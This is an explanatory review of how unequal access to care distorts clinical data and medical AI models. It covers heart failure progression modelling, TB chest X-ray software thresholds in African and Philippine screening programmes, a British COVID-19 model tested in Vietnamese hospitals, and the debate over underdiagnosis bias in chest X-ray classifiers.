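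Researchers who design exams and questionnaires face the same problem when they compare groups on a hidden trait, such as ability or depression. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) explains that they need an "anchor", a question known to work the same way in every group. A bad anchor makes the comparison wrong. In one of the paper's examples, three of five questions work identically in two groups, while the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. Using the question with the 0.8-unit advantage as the anchor raises that group's estimated average by 0.8 and makes the three sound questions look biased against it. The predicted answers are the same as with a sound anchor, so the data can't reveal the error.

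By this logic, a progression model could let some measurements depend on the group if at least one other measurement did not, but identifying that one would require outside evidence. Chiang and colleagues in effect use all their measurements as anchors.

### What a model gets wrong when it ignores a difference

With the measurements fixed in this way, Chiang and colleagues prove that the observed data determine all the other quantities in the model. They also prove that ignoring any one of the three differences between groups biases the severity estimates. A model that ignores the difference underestimates severity in a group that starts care sicker, gets worse faster or visits less often at the same severity, and overestimates it in a group with the opposite difference. The proofs consider one difference at a time. The result still holds with several differences if they all disadvantage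 the same group, but differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

For initial severity, the reason is the same as in the scan example. When a measurement is ambiguous, a model that ignores the group relies on an average that is too low for patients who arrive late. The argument for the speed of progression is similar.

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and half the patients in each have severe disease while the other half have mild disease. In a given period, 75% of A's severe patients and 36% of its mild patients see a doctor at least once. Patients in B visit half as often as patients in A with the same severity, so 50% of B's severe patients and 20% of its mild patients see a doctor at least once. The table shows the chance that a patient has severe disease.

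| | Group A | Group B | Model that ignores the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient made a visit | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Patient made no visit | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Members of group B seek care less readily, so a visit is slightly stronger evidence of severe disease in them, and not visiting is weaker evidence of good health. The model that ignores group membership therefore underestimates B's severity whether or not the person visits.

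However, the published theorem is too broad because it covers any group that visits less often at every level of severity. If 40% of B's severe patients and 30% of its mild patients saw a doctor, B would still visit less at both levels. But only 57% of its visitors would have severe disease, and a model that ignored the group would overestimate that share at 64%. The theorem holds for the researchers' model, where poor access reduces the visit rate by the same proportion at every severity. Real access problems may not follow this pattern. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026) note in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data* that limited access may reduce visits among the sickest patients in particular.

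Chiang and colleagues also measured the bias in simulations. They generated datasets of 1,000 patients in two groups and fitted the full model and three versions that each ignored one difference. The table shows the average error in estimated severity, where one unit is the standard deviation of initial severity in the reference group.

| Difference ignored | Underserved group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
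| None | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Initial severity | −0.89 | +1.02 |
| Speed of progression | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 |

Ignoring initial severity caused by far the largest errors, but the simulated gaps between groups were very large. The settings imply that in half of the datasets, the groups' average initial severity differed by more than 2.7 units, about ten times the gaps the researchers later found in real patients. They also imply that in half of the datasets, one group visited nearly four times as often as the other, or more. The errors in real data are therefore probably much smaller than those in the table. The simulated patients also followed the model's own assumptions, so the results show only that the method works when those assumptions are true.

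### Heart failure patients in New York

The real data came from Weill Cornell Medical Center, part of the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system, and covered 2012 to 2020. Chiang and colleagues selected 2,942 patients who had heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction and probably received most of their heart care within the system. The model used ejection fraction, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone the heart releases under strain.

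Average severity at the first visit was 0.22 units higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 0.27 units higher for Asian patients. Severity rose by an average of 0.62 units over 8.5 years, the length of the longest patient record, so a gap of 0.22 units corresponds to about 3.0 years of progression. By the same calculation, Asian patients made their first visit 3.8 years later in the course of the disease than White patients. Black patients also made 10% fewer visits than White patients with equally severe disease.

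The researchers then compared the full model with a version without any group differences. The full model gave lower severity estimates for White patients and higher ones for the other three groups. It also placed more visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter, which could affect who gets priority if a hospital uses this kind of ranking to allocate specialist care.

Patients who enter care later in the course of a disease can still be younger when they do. Northwestern University's *Black adults face heart failure nearly 14 years earlier than white patients* (2025) describes a study of more than 42,000 patients at 713 US hospitals, which compared ages at first hospitalisation for heart failure. This age gap is compatible with later entry into care. For example, one person's disease might start at 45 and another's at 62. If the first person sees a doctor after eight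 years, at 53, and the second after five years, at 67, the first is 14 years younger at that visit but has had the disease for three years longer.

### How reliable the heart failure estimates are

Nobody has a true severity score for these patients, so Chiang and colleagues could only test the model indirectly. They found that its estimates agreed with medical knowledge, for instance that BNP rises as heart failure gets worse. They also used each patient's first three years of data to predict later measurements. These predictions correlated with the real values at 0.51 for ejection fraction and 0.31 for BNP, but only 0.03 for heart rate. For ejection fraction and BNP together, the average error was 28%, which was better than the 39% from fitting a separate straight line to each patient's data but worse than the 22% from repeating the patient's last value. The model therefore captures some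 real information about the disease, but these tests don't establish that it measures the gaps between groups correctly.

The figures in years are less certain than the gaps in severity because they depend on the disease worsening at a constant speed, including before the first visit, when the model has no data. The speed of 0.62 units comes from patients already under care. If heart failure progressed twice as fast without treatment, the gap of 3.0 years for Black patients would shrink to 1.5. Progression may not be steady under treatment either, since a patient can improve on medication and later get worse.

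A patient's first recorded visit may also not be their first visit to a doctor. Someone who had treatment elsewhere, or before 2012, would enter the records with advanced disease even if they first saw a doctor early. The researchers kept only patients with at least two ejection fraction or BNP results six months or more apart. This rule removes people who arrived late and died soon after, or who never came back, so the true gap at entry could be larger. The Asian estimate also rests on a fairly small group, since only 153 of the 1,834 patients with three or more visits were Asian.

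The gap in visits is also hard to interpret because the researchers counted only visits with an ejection fraction or BNP result. Black patients could have seen doctors as often as White patients but had fewer of these tests. Yang and colleagues argue for modelling visits and tests separately. In data from All of Us, they found that the typical patient with at least one blood glucose result had a glucose test at only 9.1% of outpatient visits. In their simulations, correcting for irregular visits but not for the decision to test could produce more bias than making no correction.

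BNP may also be a poor anchor. *Differences in natriuretic peptide response in self-identified white and black individuals* (Shetty, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found lower levels of natriuretic peptides, the family of hormones that includes BNP, in Black people than in white people, starting in childhood. *Racial differences in low natriuretic peptide levels* (Gangavelli, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 31,704 patients hospitalized with heart failure and found that Black patients had 1.53 times the odds of an unexpectedly low BNP level, after adjustment for other factors. If BNP is lower in Black patients at the same severity, the New York model underestimated how sick they were, and their gap at entry was larger than 0.22 units.

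Some laboratories measure a related substance, NT-proBNP, which Chiang and colleagues converted to BNP by dividing by 6.25 for everyone. A single conversion factor may not suit both Black and white patients. In the trial by Shetty and colleagues, exercise raised BNP by about 60% in both groups, but it raised NT-proBNP by 11% in Black participants and 23% in white participants. This is weak evidence about heart failure, though, because the trial involved 80 healthy young adults, and resting BNP levels were almost the same in both groups.

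Research outside New York also suggests that Black patients enter care later. *Disparity in the Setting of Incident Heart Failure Diagnosis* (Sandhu, Tisdale and colleagues, 2021) examined 959,438 patients in the United States who were newly diagnosed with heart failure. Doctors diagnosed 38% of them in an emergency department or during a hospital stay, and 46% of that group had had possible symptoms in the previous six months. Black patients had 1.18 times the odds of White patients of being diagnosed in these settings. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. However, the place of diagnosis is only a rough guide to severity.

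The effect of late recognition varies by disadvantaged group and by disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used blood tests taken at enrolment in a study to compare people with the same measured severity. Of the participants whose results indicated diabetes, 19% had no record of a diagnosis or treatment, as did 62% of those whose results indicated anaemia. But after adjustment for severity, anaemia was more likely to be recorded in people from the most deprived areas and in non-white people. Measuring everyone at enrolment avoids much of the guesswork in the heart failure study, although few hospitals have such data.

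### Aligning patients without using their group

An earlier method, from *Clustering Interval-Censored Time-Series for Disease Phenotyping* (Chen, Krishnan and Sontag, 2021), estimates each patient's delay in entering care from the shape of their own record. It was designed to find subtypes of a disease, meaning groups of patients whose illness progresses differently. The paper warns that an ordinary clustering algorithm might instead separate patients who entered care early from those who entered late, making unequal access look like a biological difference.

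The SubLign method assumes that each measurement follows a characteristic curve in each disease subtype. It shifts a patient's record along the curve to test a range of possible delays in entering care, then keeps the delay that fits best. For example, if a measurement rises steeply in early disease and then levels off, a patient whose readings are high and flat from the first visit probably entered late.

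The researchers proved that this procedure can recover both the delay and the subtype if the measurements contain no noise, each patient has enough of them, and at least one patient in every subtype entered without delay. They also tested SubLign on noisy data from 1,534 heart failure patients. They made two copies of each test patient's record, then removed the first year from one and the last year from the other. The copy without its first year starts later in the disease, so SubLign should assign it a longer delay. It did so for 71% of patients, compared with 58% and 54% for two other methods. Guessing would give about 50%, so a one-year shift was often too small for SubLign to detect.

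SubLign does not require data on a patient's race or insurance, and it can identify a patient who entered care late even in a group that usually enters early. But it depends on repeated measurements, and underserved patients often have few. The group average used by Chiang and colleagues adds the most information when a patient has only one or two noisy readings. SubLign also assumes that the delay in entering care is unrelated to the disease subtype, which its developers admit could easily be false. If a subtype were more common among people with poor access, the method could fail to separate the course of the disease from the stage at which those people entered care.

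### What the group information represents

In the scan example, the group-aware model is more accurate on average because it has learned that B's patients arrive late. Its 67% estimate for B reflects the screening gap, not the biology of B's members. If B's screening matched A's, the correct figure for both groups would be 40%.

Even while the gap exists, the group average can mislead doctors about individuals. In the example, 10% of cancers found by screening and 60% of those found through symptoms are advanced, in both groups. When the scan shows the feature, these figures rise to 18% and 75%. If a member of B has the feature and the cancer was found by screening, the risk of advanced disease is therefore 18%. The group-aware model estimates 67% for that patient, which is further off than the 55% from the model that ignores the group.

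A model given the way each cancer was found would estimate severity correctly for everyone, and adding the patient's group would not improve its estimates. In real data, the route to diagnosis would rarely capture every difference in access, but it is closer to the cause than the group is. Chiang and colleagues give a similar example of a patient with ambiguous symptoms who travelled three hours to an emergency department. The journey is a reason to suspect more severe disease, whatever the patient's race. Their heart failure model nevertheless uses race and ethnicity as proxies for whatever delays care. There is a wider dispute over whether medical models should take race as an input at all.

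A model can also use a patient's group to infer the stage of their disease, then remove the group's effect on testing from the final prediction. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, model a disease with three hidden stages: none, early and late. A patient's group can affect both the risk of getting the disease and the chance of a test at each stage before the last. The researchers then estimate each patient's risk of being diagnosed if doctors tested everyone as often as they test the best-monitored group. This prediction still reflects real differences in disease risk between groups.

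In simulations, a standard model predicted too few cases in the undertested group, where the true number was 1.34 times the prediction. The correction lowered this ratio to 1.02. In British records of chronic kidney disease, the undertested patients were those without diabetes, since having diabetes raised the odds of a kidney test about tenfold. For these patients, the correction lowered the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. Nobody can observe how many diagnoses equal testing would have produced, so the ratios from the British records rely on an estimate of that number.

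This method also needs an anchor. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that patients with late-stage disease get tested at the same rate in every group, because their symptoms are too serious to miss. This assumption is reasonable if poor access mainly delays the detection of mild disease, but not if cost or distance keeps very sick people away from doctors.

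## What happens when the model is used elsewhere

Doctors may use a model in a hospital, country or screening programme where people have better or worse access to care than the people in its training data. Access can also change at the original hospital after training. In either case, the model may rely on a link between patient group and disease severity that no longer holds. The mix of mild and severe cases may also differ, which changes how many cases the model detects.

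### When a group's baseline goes out of date

In the screening example used earlier, 25% of group A's cancers and 50% of group B's are advanced at diagnosis, because screening finds fewer of group B's cancers. For patients with the scan feature that doubles the odds of advanced disease, the group-aware model estimates a risk of 40% in group A and 67% in group B, and both estimates are correct when training ends.

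Suppose a new programme screens B as often as A. The correct risk for B's patients with the feature falls to 40%, the same as in A, but the model still uses B's old baseline and estimates 67%. If screening in A instead drops to B's old level, the correct risk for A's patients with the feature rises to 67%, but the model still estimates 40%.

| Situation | Correct risk | Group-aware model | Model that ignores the group |
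|---|---|---|---|
| A at training | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| B at training | 67% | 67% | 55% |
| B after screening improves | 40% | 67% | 55% |
| A after losing access | 67% | 40% | 55% |

The harm depends on what doctors do with the estimate. Suppose they order extra tests for anyone with a risk above 50%, and the feature appears in 80% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. Before the new programme, the model flags 60 of every 100 patients in B, of whom 40 have advanced disease. Afterwards it flags 50, of whom only 20 have advanced disease, and none of them has a true risk above the 50% threshold.

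The error is more dangerous in group A. After A loses access, 50 of every 100 patients have advanced disease, and 40 of those 50 have the feature. A model with the correct baseline would flag all 40, but the outdated model flags none.

Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs spreads the error more evenly but doesn't remove it. Once B's screening improves, the model without group membership overestimates the risk by about 15 percentage points for everyone with the feature. The model with group membership is correct for A but overestimates the risk for B by 27 points.

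Checking the AUC within each group would not reveal the problem, because the model still ranks B's patients as well as before. A fairness correction fitted to the old access gap can go out of date in the same way.

A model could become outdated within a few years, since the link between deprivation and late-stage lung cancer in England reversed in about five.

### When the mix of mild and severe cases changes

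Now take a different model, one that detects cancer instead of estimating its stage. Suppose it finds 60% of early cancers and 95% of advanced ones in both groups. Its overall sensitivity is 0.60 plus 0.35 times the share of cases that are advanced:

- Group A: 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.69
- Group B: 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.78

The model finds 69% of A's cancers and 78% of B's, so it appears to work better for the underserved group. When screening reaches B, the model's sensitivity for that group falls to 69%. A hospital might blame the software, although the model works as before and B's patients are being diagnosed earlier. Reporting sensitivity separately for early and advanced disease would avoid this confusion, because those figures stay at 60% and 95%.

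Glaucoma research shows roughly how large such differences are in practice. Researchers can adapt RETFound, a model trained on about 1.7 million eye images, to particular diseases. *Evaluating a Foundation Artificial Intelligence Model for Glaucoma Detection* (2024) adapted it to detect glaucoma in photographs of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The dataset had 9,787 photographs from 2,329 people.

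The model's AUC was 0.95 for moderate to severe glaucoma and 0.84 for mild glaucoma. It was nearly the same for Black participants (0.87) as for the others (0.86). A developer who compared only racial groups would not see that the model might do worse where most glaucoma is mild.

If the healthy comparison group stays the same, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for mild and more severe disease, weighted by the number of cases of each. About three-quarters of the glaucoma cases of known severity were mild, which gives an overall AUC of 0.87, close to the reported 0.86. It would be about 0.90 if half of the cases were mild, and 0.85 if nine in ten were.

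Severity has a larger effect on sensitivity at a fixed threshold. In *A Novel Multimodal Implementation of a Foundation Artificial Intelligence Model*, Chuter, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested versions of RETFound that used photographs, optical coherence tomography (OCT, which scans the layers of the retina) or both. The test set came from 200 people. The table shows sensitivity at a false positive rate of 5%.

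| Input | Mild | Moderate to severe | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 36% | 68% | 41% | 50% |
| OCT | 62% | 86% | 64% | 77% |
| Both | 66% | 85% | 61% | 83% |

More severe glaucoma, on average, among Black participants could help explain the higher sensitivity in that group. But severity cannot be the whole explanation for the version that used both inputs, because its racial gap in sensitivity is 22 points, while the gap between mild and more severe disease is 19. The racial comparison involved 76 Black and 113 White participants, and none of the differences in AUC between the two groups was statistically significant.

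Real differences in access may also have a smaller effect than the A and B example suggests. In the English glaucoma clinics that Rathore and colleagues studied, the share of patients with advanced vision loss was seven percentage points higher in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. A difference of that size in the share of more severe cases would change the photograph model's overall sensitivity by only about two percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined severe disease differently.

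### Other differences between sites

The rarer a disease is, the less likely a person flagged by the model is to have it. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it. In a clinic where 11% of patients have the disease, 27% of those flagged have it. In a community where 1% have it, only 3% of those flagged do. Prevalence alone does not change sensitivity, the false positive rate or the AUC, because all three are calculated from rates measured separately in sick and healthy people.

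A change in severity mainly affects the scores of people with the disease, so it changes sensitivity but leaves the false positive rate about the same, unless the people without the disease also differ. A new X-ray machine can shift everyone's scores. Differences in records can change the model's input, as when a blood test is missing, or make a correct flag look like a mistake, as when a diagnosis is missing.

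These patterns are clues to why a model performs differently at a new site, but they are seldom conclusive because most sites differ in several ways.

### Tuberculosis software in clinics and communities

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) is a useful test case because health services use the same products in very different settings. Clinics use it for people who come in with a cough or other symptoms. Screening teams take it into communities to find people who have not sought care or could not get it. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.8 million people fell ill with TB in 2023 and that about 2.7 million of them were not diagnosed or not officially reported.

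The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. People whose X-rays score above a threshold give a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for TB bacteria. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed this use in 2021 for people aged 15 or over. Most studies judge the software against an older WHO target of at least 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of at most 30%.

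Community screening finds many people who would not have gone to a clinic. The review *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* cites a mobile screening programme in Nigeria in which 115 of 174 people with TB had no chronic cough. Such people often have fewer bacteria in their lungs and less visible damage. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis of three products in which sensitivity was 12 to 17 percentage points lower when a patient's sputum had too few bacteria to show up under a microscope.

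Scott and colleagues pooled five South African studies from 2016 to 2023 to measure how accurately the product CAD4TB (version 7) detects TB on X-rays in the community. The X-rays came from 501 people with TB, 57% of whom had no symptoms, and 938 people without TB. The AUC was 0.83 overall, 0.85 among people with symptoms and 0.79 among people without them.

At the manufacturer's threshold of 50, the software found only 62% of the people with TB. To find 90%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 5, and the software then also flagged 55% of the people without TB. The table applies their results to 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB.

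| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | TB cases the software misses | People who need a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 10% | 38 | 1,082 |
| 24 | 76% | 29% | 24 | 2,987 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 10 | 5,545 |

The cases that the software missed at low thresholds may have been less infectious. In a smaller analysis, Scott and colleagues identified 44 people who probably had infectious TB, and the software found all of them at a threshold of 5. But they counted a cavity on the X-ray as one sign of infectious disease, and the software is likely to detect cavities anyway.

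Other differences between patients mattered at least as much as symptoms. The AUC was 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it. It was 0.77 for people with a history of TB and 0.84 for the rest. HIV can make TB harder to see on an X-ray, and earlier TB leaves scars that resemble active disease. The software could therefore perform differently in two places with the same share of symptom-free cases.

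CAD4TB appears to perform better in clinics. Chen and colleagues report that it reached 90% sensitivity with a false positive rate of about 30% in people with symptoms from five countries, compared with 55% in the South African communities. The difference may arise because milder cases are harder to find, but the countries also differed, and the researchers had chosen the threshold to suit the five-country data.

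### A closer comparison in southern Africa

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) used the same version of CAD4TB on clinic and community data. The clinic data came from 1,220 people with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, of whom 134 had TB. The community data came from 5,304 participants in Lesotho's national TB survey, of whom 154 had TB.

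| | Clinic patients | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Threshold for 90% sensitivity | 27 | 16 |
| Threshold for a 30% false positive rate | 29 | 27 |

The AUCs are almost the same, but a screening team that used the clinic threshold of 27 in the survey would have found fewer than 90% of the cases. The threshold that gives a 30% false positive rate barely changed, so people without TB probably had similar scores in both settings. The threshold needed to find 90% of cases fell by 11 points, so the hardest cases to detect had lower scores in the survey, possibly because their disease was milder.

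The X-ray equipment could also explain the gap between the clinics and the survey. Judging by the published counts, the clinic study used two types of machine and the survey used three others. Within the survey, the threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 depending on the machine, a wider range than the gap between the clinics and the survey. Some of these thresholds are very uncertain, since one machine had only 17 TB cases. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of severity from that of equipment.

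### How programmes reset the threshold

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), WHO guidance advises each programme to decide what sensitivity it needs and then use local data to find a threshold that achieves it. A software update can make that threshold wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an update to the product Lunit INSIGHT that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have increased the false positive rate from 54% to 77%.

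Many programmes cannot afford a full local study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of residents live in extreme poverty. Before the mobile screening team began using CAD4TB, its radiologists sent about 35% of participants for a sputum test. The team chose a starting threshold of 25 to refer the same share.

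After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, with referrals at 32.6%, the team raised it to 32 to suit the laboratory's capacity and the views of staff. Referrals then fell below 25%. The share of all participants who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a drop of seven people per 1,000.

The higher threshold may have missed those people, or the team may have been visiting areas with less TB. The data are not enough to tell which, because people below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms. Limiting testing in this way kept the number of tests manageable, but it meant the programme could not measure what share of TB cases it was finding.

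### Participants without a sputum test

To save money, most screening studies test only people who have symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The missing tests are due to the study design rather than poor access to care, but they distort the results in much the same way as undertesting distorts hospital records.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR, a product that scores X-rays from 0 to 1. For most of the study, the researchers asked anyone who scored at least 0.1 for sputum. Of the 7,219 people with a valid result, 382 had TB, and 327 of those had scored at least 0.5, the manufacturer's threshold. If nobody else had TB, the software's sensitivity at that threshold would be 86%.

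However, 43,886 people scored below 0.1 and had no sputum test. If 0.1% of them had TB, the software missed 44 more cases in this group, and its overall sensitivity was about 77%. If 0.3% had TB, it missed 132 in this group, and its overall sensitivity was about 64%. The researchers' own estimates were slightly higher, at 79% and 66%, partly because they left out the first five months, when fewer people had a sputum test. They estimated an AUC of 0.92 under the first assumption and 0.83 under the second.

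The first assumption is probably closer to the truth. Sung and colleagues based it on a Ugandan study that tested every participant. The 0.3% figure was the estimated rate for the whole country, and people with nearly normal X-rays should have less TB than average. Still, changing the assumed rate by two cases per 1,000 people changed the AUC by more than the difference in AUC between people with and without symptoms in South Africa.

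Leaving out untested people also raises the measured false positive rate. Suppose a community has 1,000 people without TB, and only the 300 with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray get a sputum test. If the software flags 150 of those 300 and none of the others, its false positive rate is 50% among those tested but 15% in the whole community.

This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Earlier evaluations of qXR that counted only people who had been tested reported false positive rates of 38% to more than 50% at a sensitivity of 90%. In Uganda, where the researchers counted everyone, the rate was 16% at about the same sensitivity. The South African rate of 55% is probably also too high for a whole community, because many participants entered the analysis after reporting symptoms or having an abnormal X-ray. The survey data from Lesotho left out 33,284 people with no laboratory result.

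Counting everyone without a test as healthy may work if TB is rare among them. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on simulated data and on 9,869 people in rural South Africa, about half of whom had laboratory results. In the simulations, analysing only the people with results gave biased estimates, while counting the others as healthy worked when fewer than 3% of the population had TB. But the researchers had set the rate of TB at 0.1% among simulated people who did not qualify for a test, and the Ugandan estimates show how much the method's accuracy depends on that rate.

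In the real South African data, most of the methods that Keter and colleagues compared gave a TB prevalence of between 0.7% and 0.9%. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of Lesotho's survey in which the estimate varied more, from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers accounted for people without a test.

No X-ray software can detect every case of TB, because some people with the disease have normal X-rays. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that, on average across 17 surveys, 83% of people with confirmed TB had an abnormal X-ray. The true share could be lower, because such surveys often do not test people with a normal X-ray and no symptoms.

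The Ugandan researchers also tried setting thresholds by age and sex. TB was about four times as common in men as in women, so a man with a score of 0.52 had roughly the same risk as a woman with a score of 0.81. At the same false positive rate, separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%. These thresholds also depend on how common TB is in each group, so they could go out of date in the same way as the baselines for groups A and B.

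### A British model in Vietnamese hospitals

When a model is moved between rich and poorer countries, almost everything about its setting can change at once. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a British model that detects COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests taken when a patient arrives at hospital. They trained it on 701 COVID-19 cases and many more pre-pandemic visits to Oxford hospitals, then tested it on 72,223 patients in four English hospital groups and 3,431 patients in two Vietnamese hospitals.

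The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 in England, but the best-performing type of model reached 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi, barely better than chance. Sensitivity alone would have hidden the problem, because in Ho Chi Minh City the model flagged 91% of patients with COVID-19, a higher share than at any English site. But it also flagged 86% of patients without it.

COVID-19 prevalence was 65% to 75% among the Vietnamese patients and 4% to 12% among the English ones. This difference would change how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease, but it cannot by itself explain the fall in AUC.

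The patients were also much sicker in Vietnam. The English data covered people who came to emergency departments, while the Vietnamese data came from intensive care units in specialist infectious disease hospitals, which mainly received severe cases. The Vietnamese patients without COVID-19 were severely ill too, often with other infections. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. Referral that brings in only the sickest patients can therefore make a model less accurate, even though one might expect severe COVID-19 to be easier to detect.

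The records also differed. One Vietnamese haemoglobin value was so low that staff may have entered it in the wrong unit, and the researchers deliberately kept such values in the data. The Vietnamese database also lacked some of the tests that the original British model used, but this does not explain the performance gap between the countries, because the English results above come from a version of the model without those tests. Estimating the missing results from similar British patients raised the AUC only to 0.59 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

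Training on local data helped more. The table shows the AUC for the British model, for a new model trained only in Ho Chi Minh City, and for the British model after further training there.

| Test hospital | British model | Local model | British model with local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Hanoi | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Even a model trained and tested in Ho Chi Minh City did much worse than the British model did in England. This suggests that part of the drop came from the task being harder in these hospitals rather than from the move between countries. But the local model had far less training data, which could have lowered its accuracy. The study cannot separate these explanations from each other or from the effects of severity, other infections and recording errors. It also lacked the demographic data to check whether errors were more common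 in particular groups of patients.

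## How to tell unequal access from biology and model error

A model may miss more disease in one group than in another because unequal access to care distorted its data, because the disease itself differs between the groups, or because the training was flawed, for instance by using too few examples from one group. Performance figures alone are not enough to identify the cause, since different causes can produce identical data.

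### Two explanations for the same data

In the earlier example of suspicious moles, 10% of one group's patients at a clinic and 25% of another's had cancer, because poor access kept most of the second group's harmless moles out of the data. Biology could produce the same percentages if everyone with a suspicious mole saw a dermatologist and the second group had fewer such moles, but a larger share of them were cancerous.

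If the photographs are the same in both cases, a developer would calculate the same AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate from them, and more data from the same clinic would not show which explanation is correct. The difference would appear if appointments became easy to get. If access is the cause, the share of the second group's patients with cancer would fall from 25% to 10%, and a model that had learned the old figure would overestimate their risk. The share would stay at 25% if biology is the cause, so the figure the model had learned would still be correct.

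Researchers need evidence from outside the dataset to choose between the explanations. They could examine a random sample of people from both groups, including those who never visited the clinic, or check whether the cancer rate changes after a second clinic opens.

Jones and colleagues call this the "no fair lunch" problem. They argue that every fairness metric and correction depends on assumptions about causes that the data cannot confirm. For example, equal accuracy across groups is a poor test of a model if the disease is naturally harder to see in one group. They suggest asking whether the difference between groups will persist where doctors use the model, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the model's use of group information. Population studies help to answer the biological question for age and Alzheimer's disease, but nobody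 has done such a study for many other differences.

### The dispute over missed disease in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They focused on the label "no finding", which means no disease on a fixed list is marked as present. If a hospital used such a model to decide who sees a doctor first, a sick patient given this label would go to the back of the queue. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a finding whom the model labelled "no finding".

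In MIMIC, the only dataset with race and insurance data, this rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In ChestX-ray14, the rates were highest for men and people over 80, but that dataset comes from a research hospital that selects patients for the illnesses it studies.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern in a model trained on both images and text.

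Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the experiment could not separate a biased model from biased data. They noted that the groups differ in age and in how often their X-rays are normal. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

A difference of this size can produce the reported pattern even if the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose an ambiguous X-ray is three times as common among people with no finding as among people with one. Such an X-ray triples the odds of "no finding", which raises the probability from 7% to 18% for a white woman over 40 and from 21% to 44% for a Black woman under 40. If the model can tell the groups apart and the shared threshold is 40%, it will label only the younger woman's X-ray "no finding".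 Over many patients, her group will have more missed disease and fewer false alarms.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and a check of the CheXpert labels against radiologists' own annotations gave "no finding" an F1 score of only 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. If doctors also miss disease more often in some groups, the test data contain the same mistakes as the training data. For example, if a group has 100 sick patients but the reports record disease in only 80, a model that finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear perfect.

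This second problem does not explain the 2021 results by itself. A fair model tested on such labels would seem to raise too many false alarms in the underserved groups, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. Their results fit both the difference in how common normal X-rays are and a model that learned to give some groups lower disease scores because doctors had missed their disease in the past. The published error rates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

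In a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and their co-authors (2022) called for researchers to account for other differences between the groups. According to Lee's (2022) news item *Diagnosis* in the magazine *The Pathologist*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied that they accepted several points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

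The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The original paper had argued that a higher rate of missed disease harms a group even if that rate results from lower prevalence, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. But the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can adjust for a difference in prevalence, but doctors may have to relabel the images if the labels are systematically wrong.

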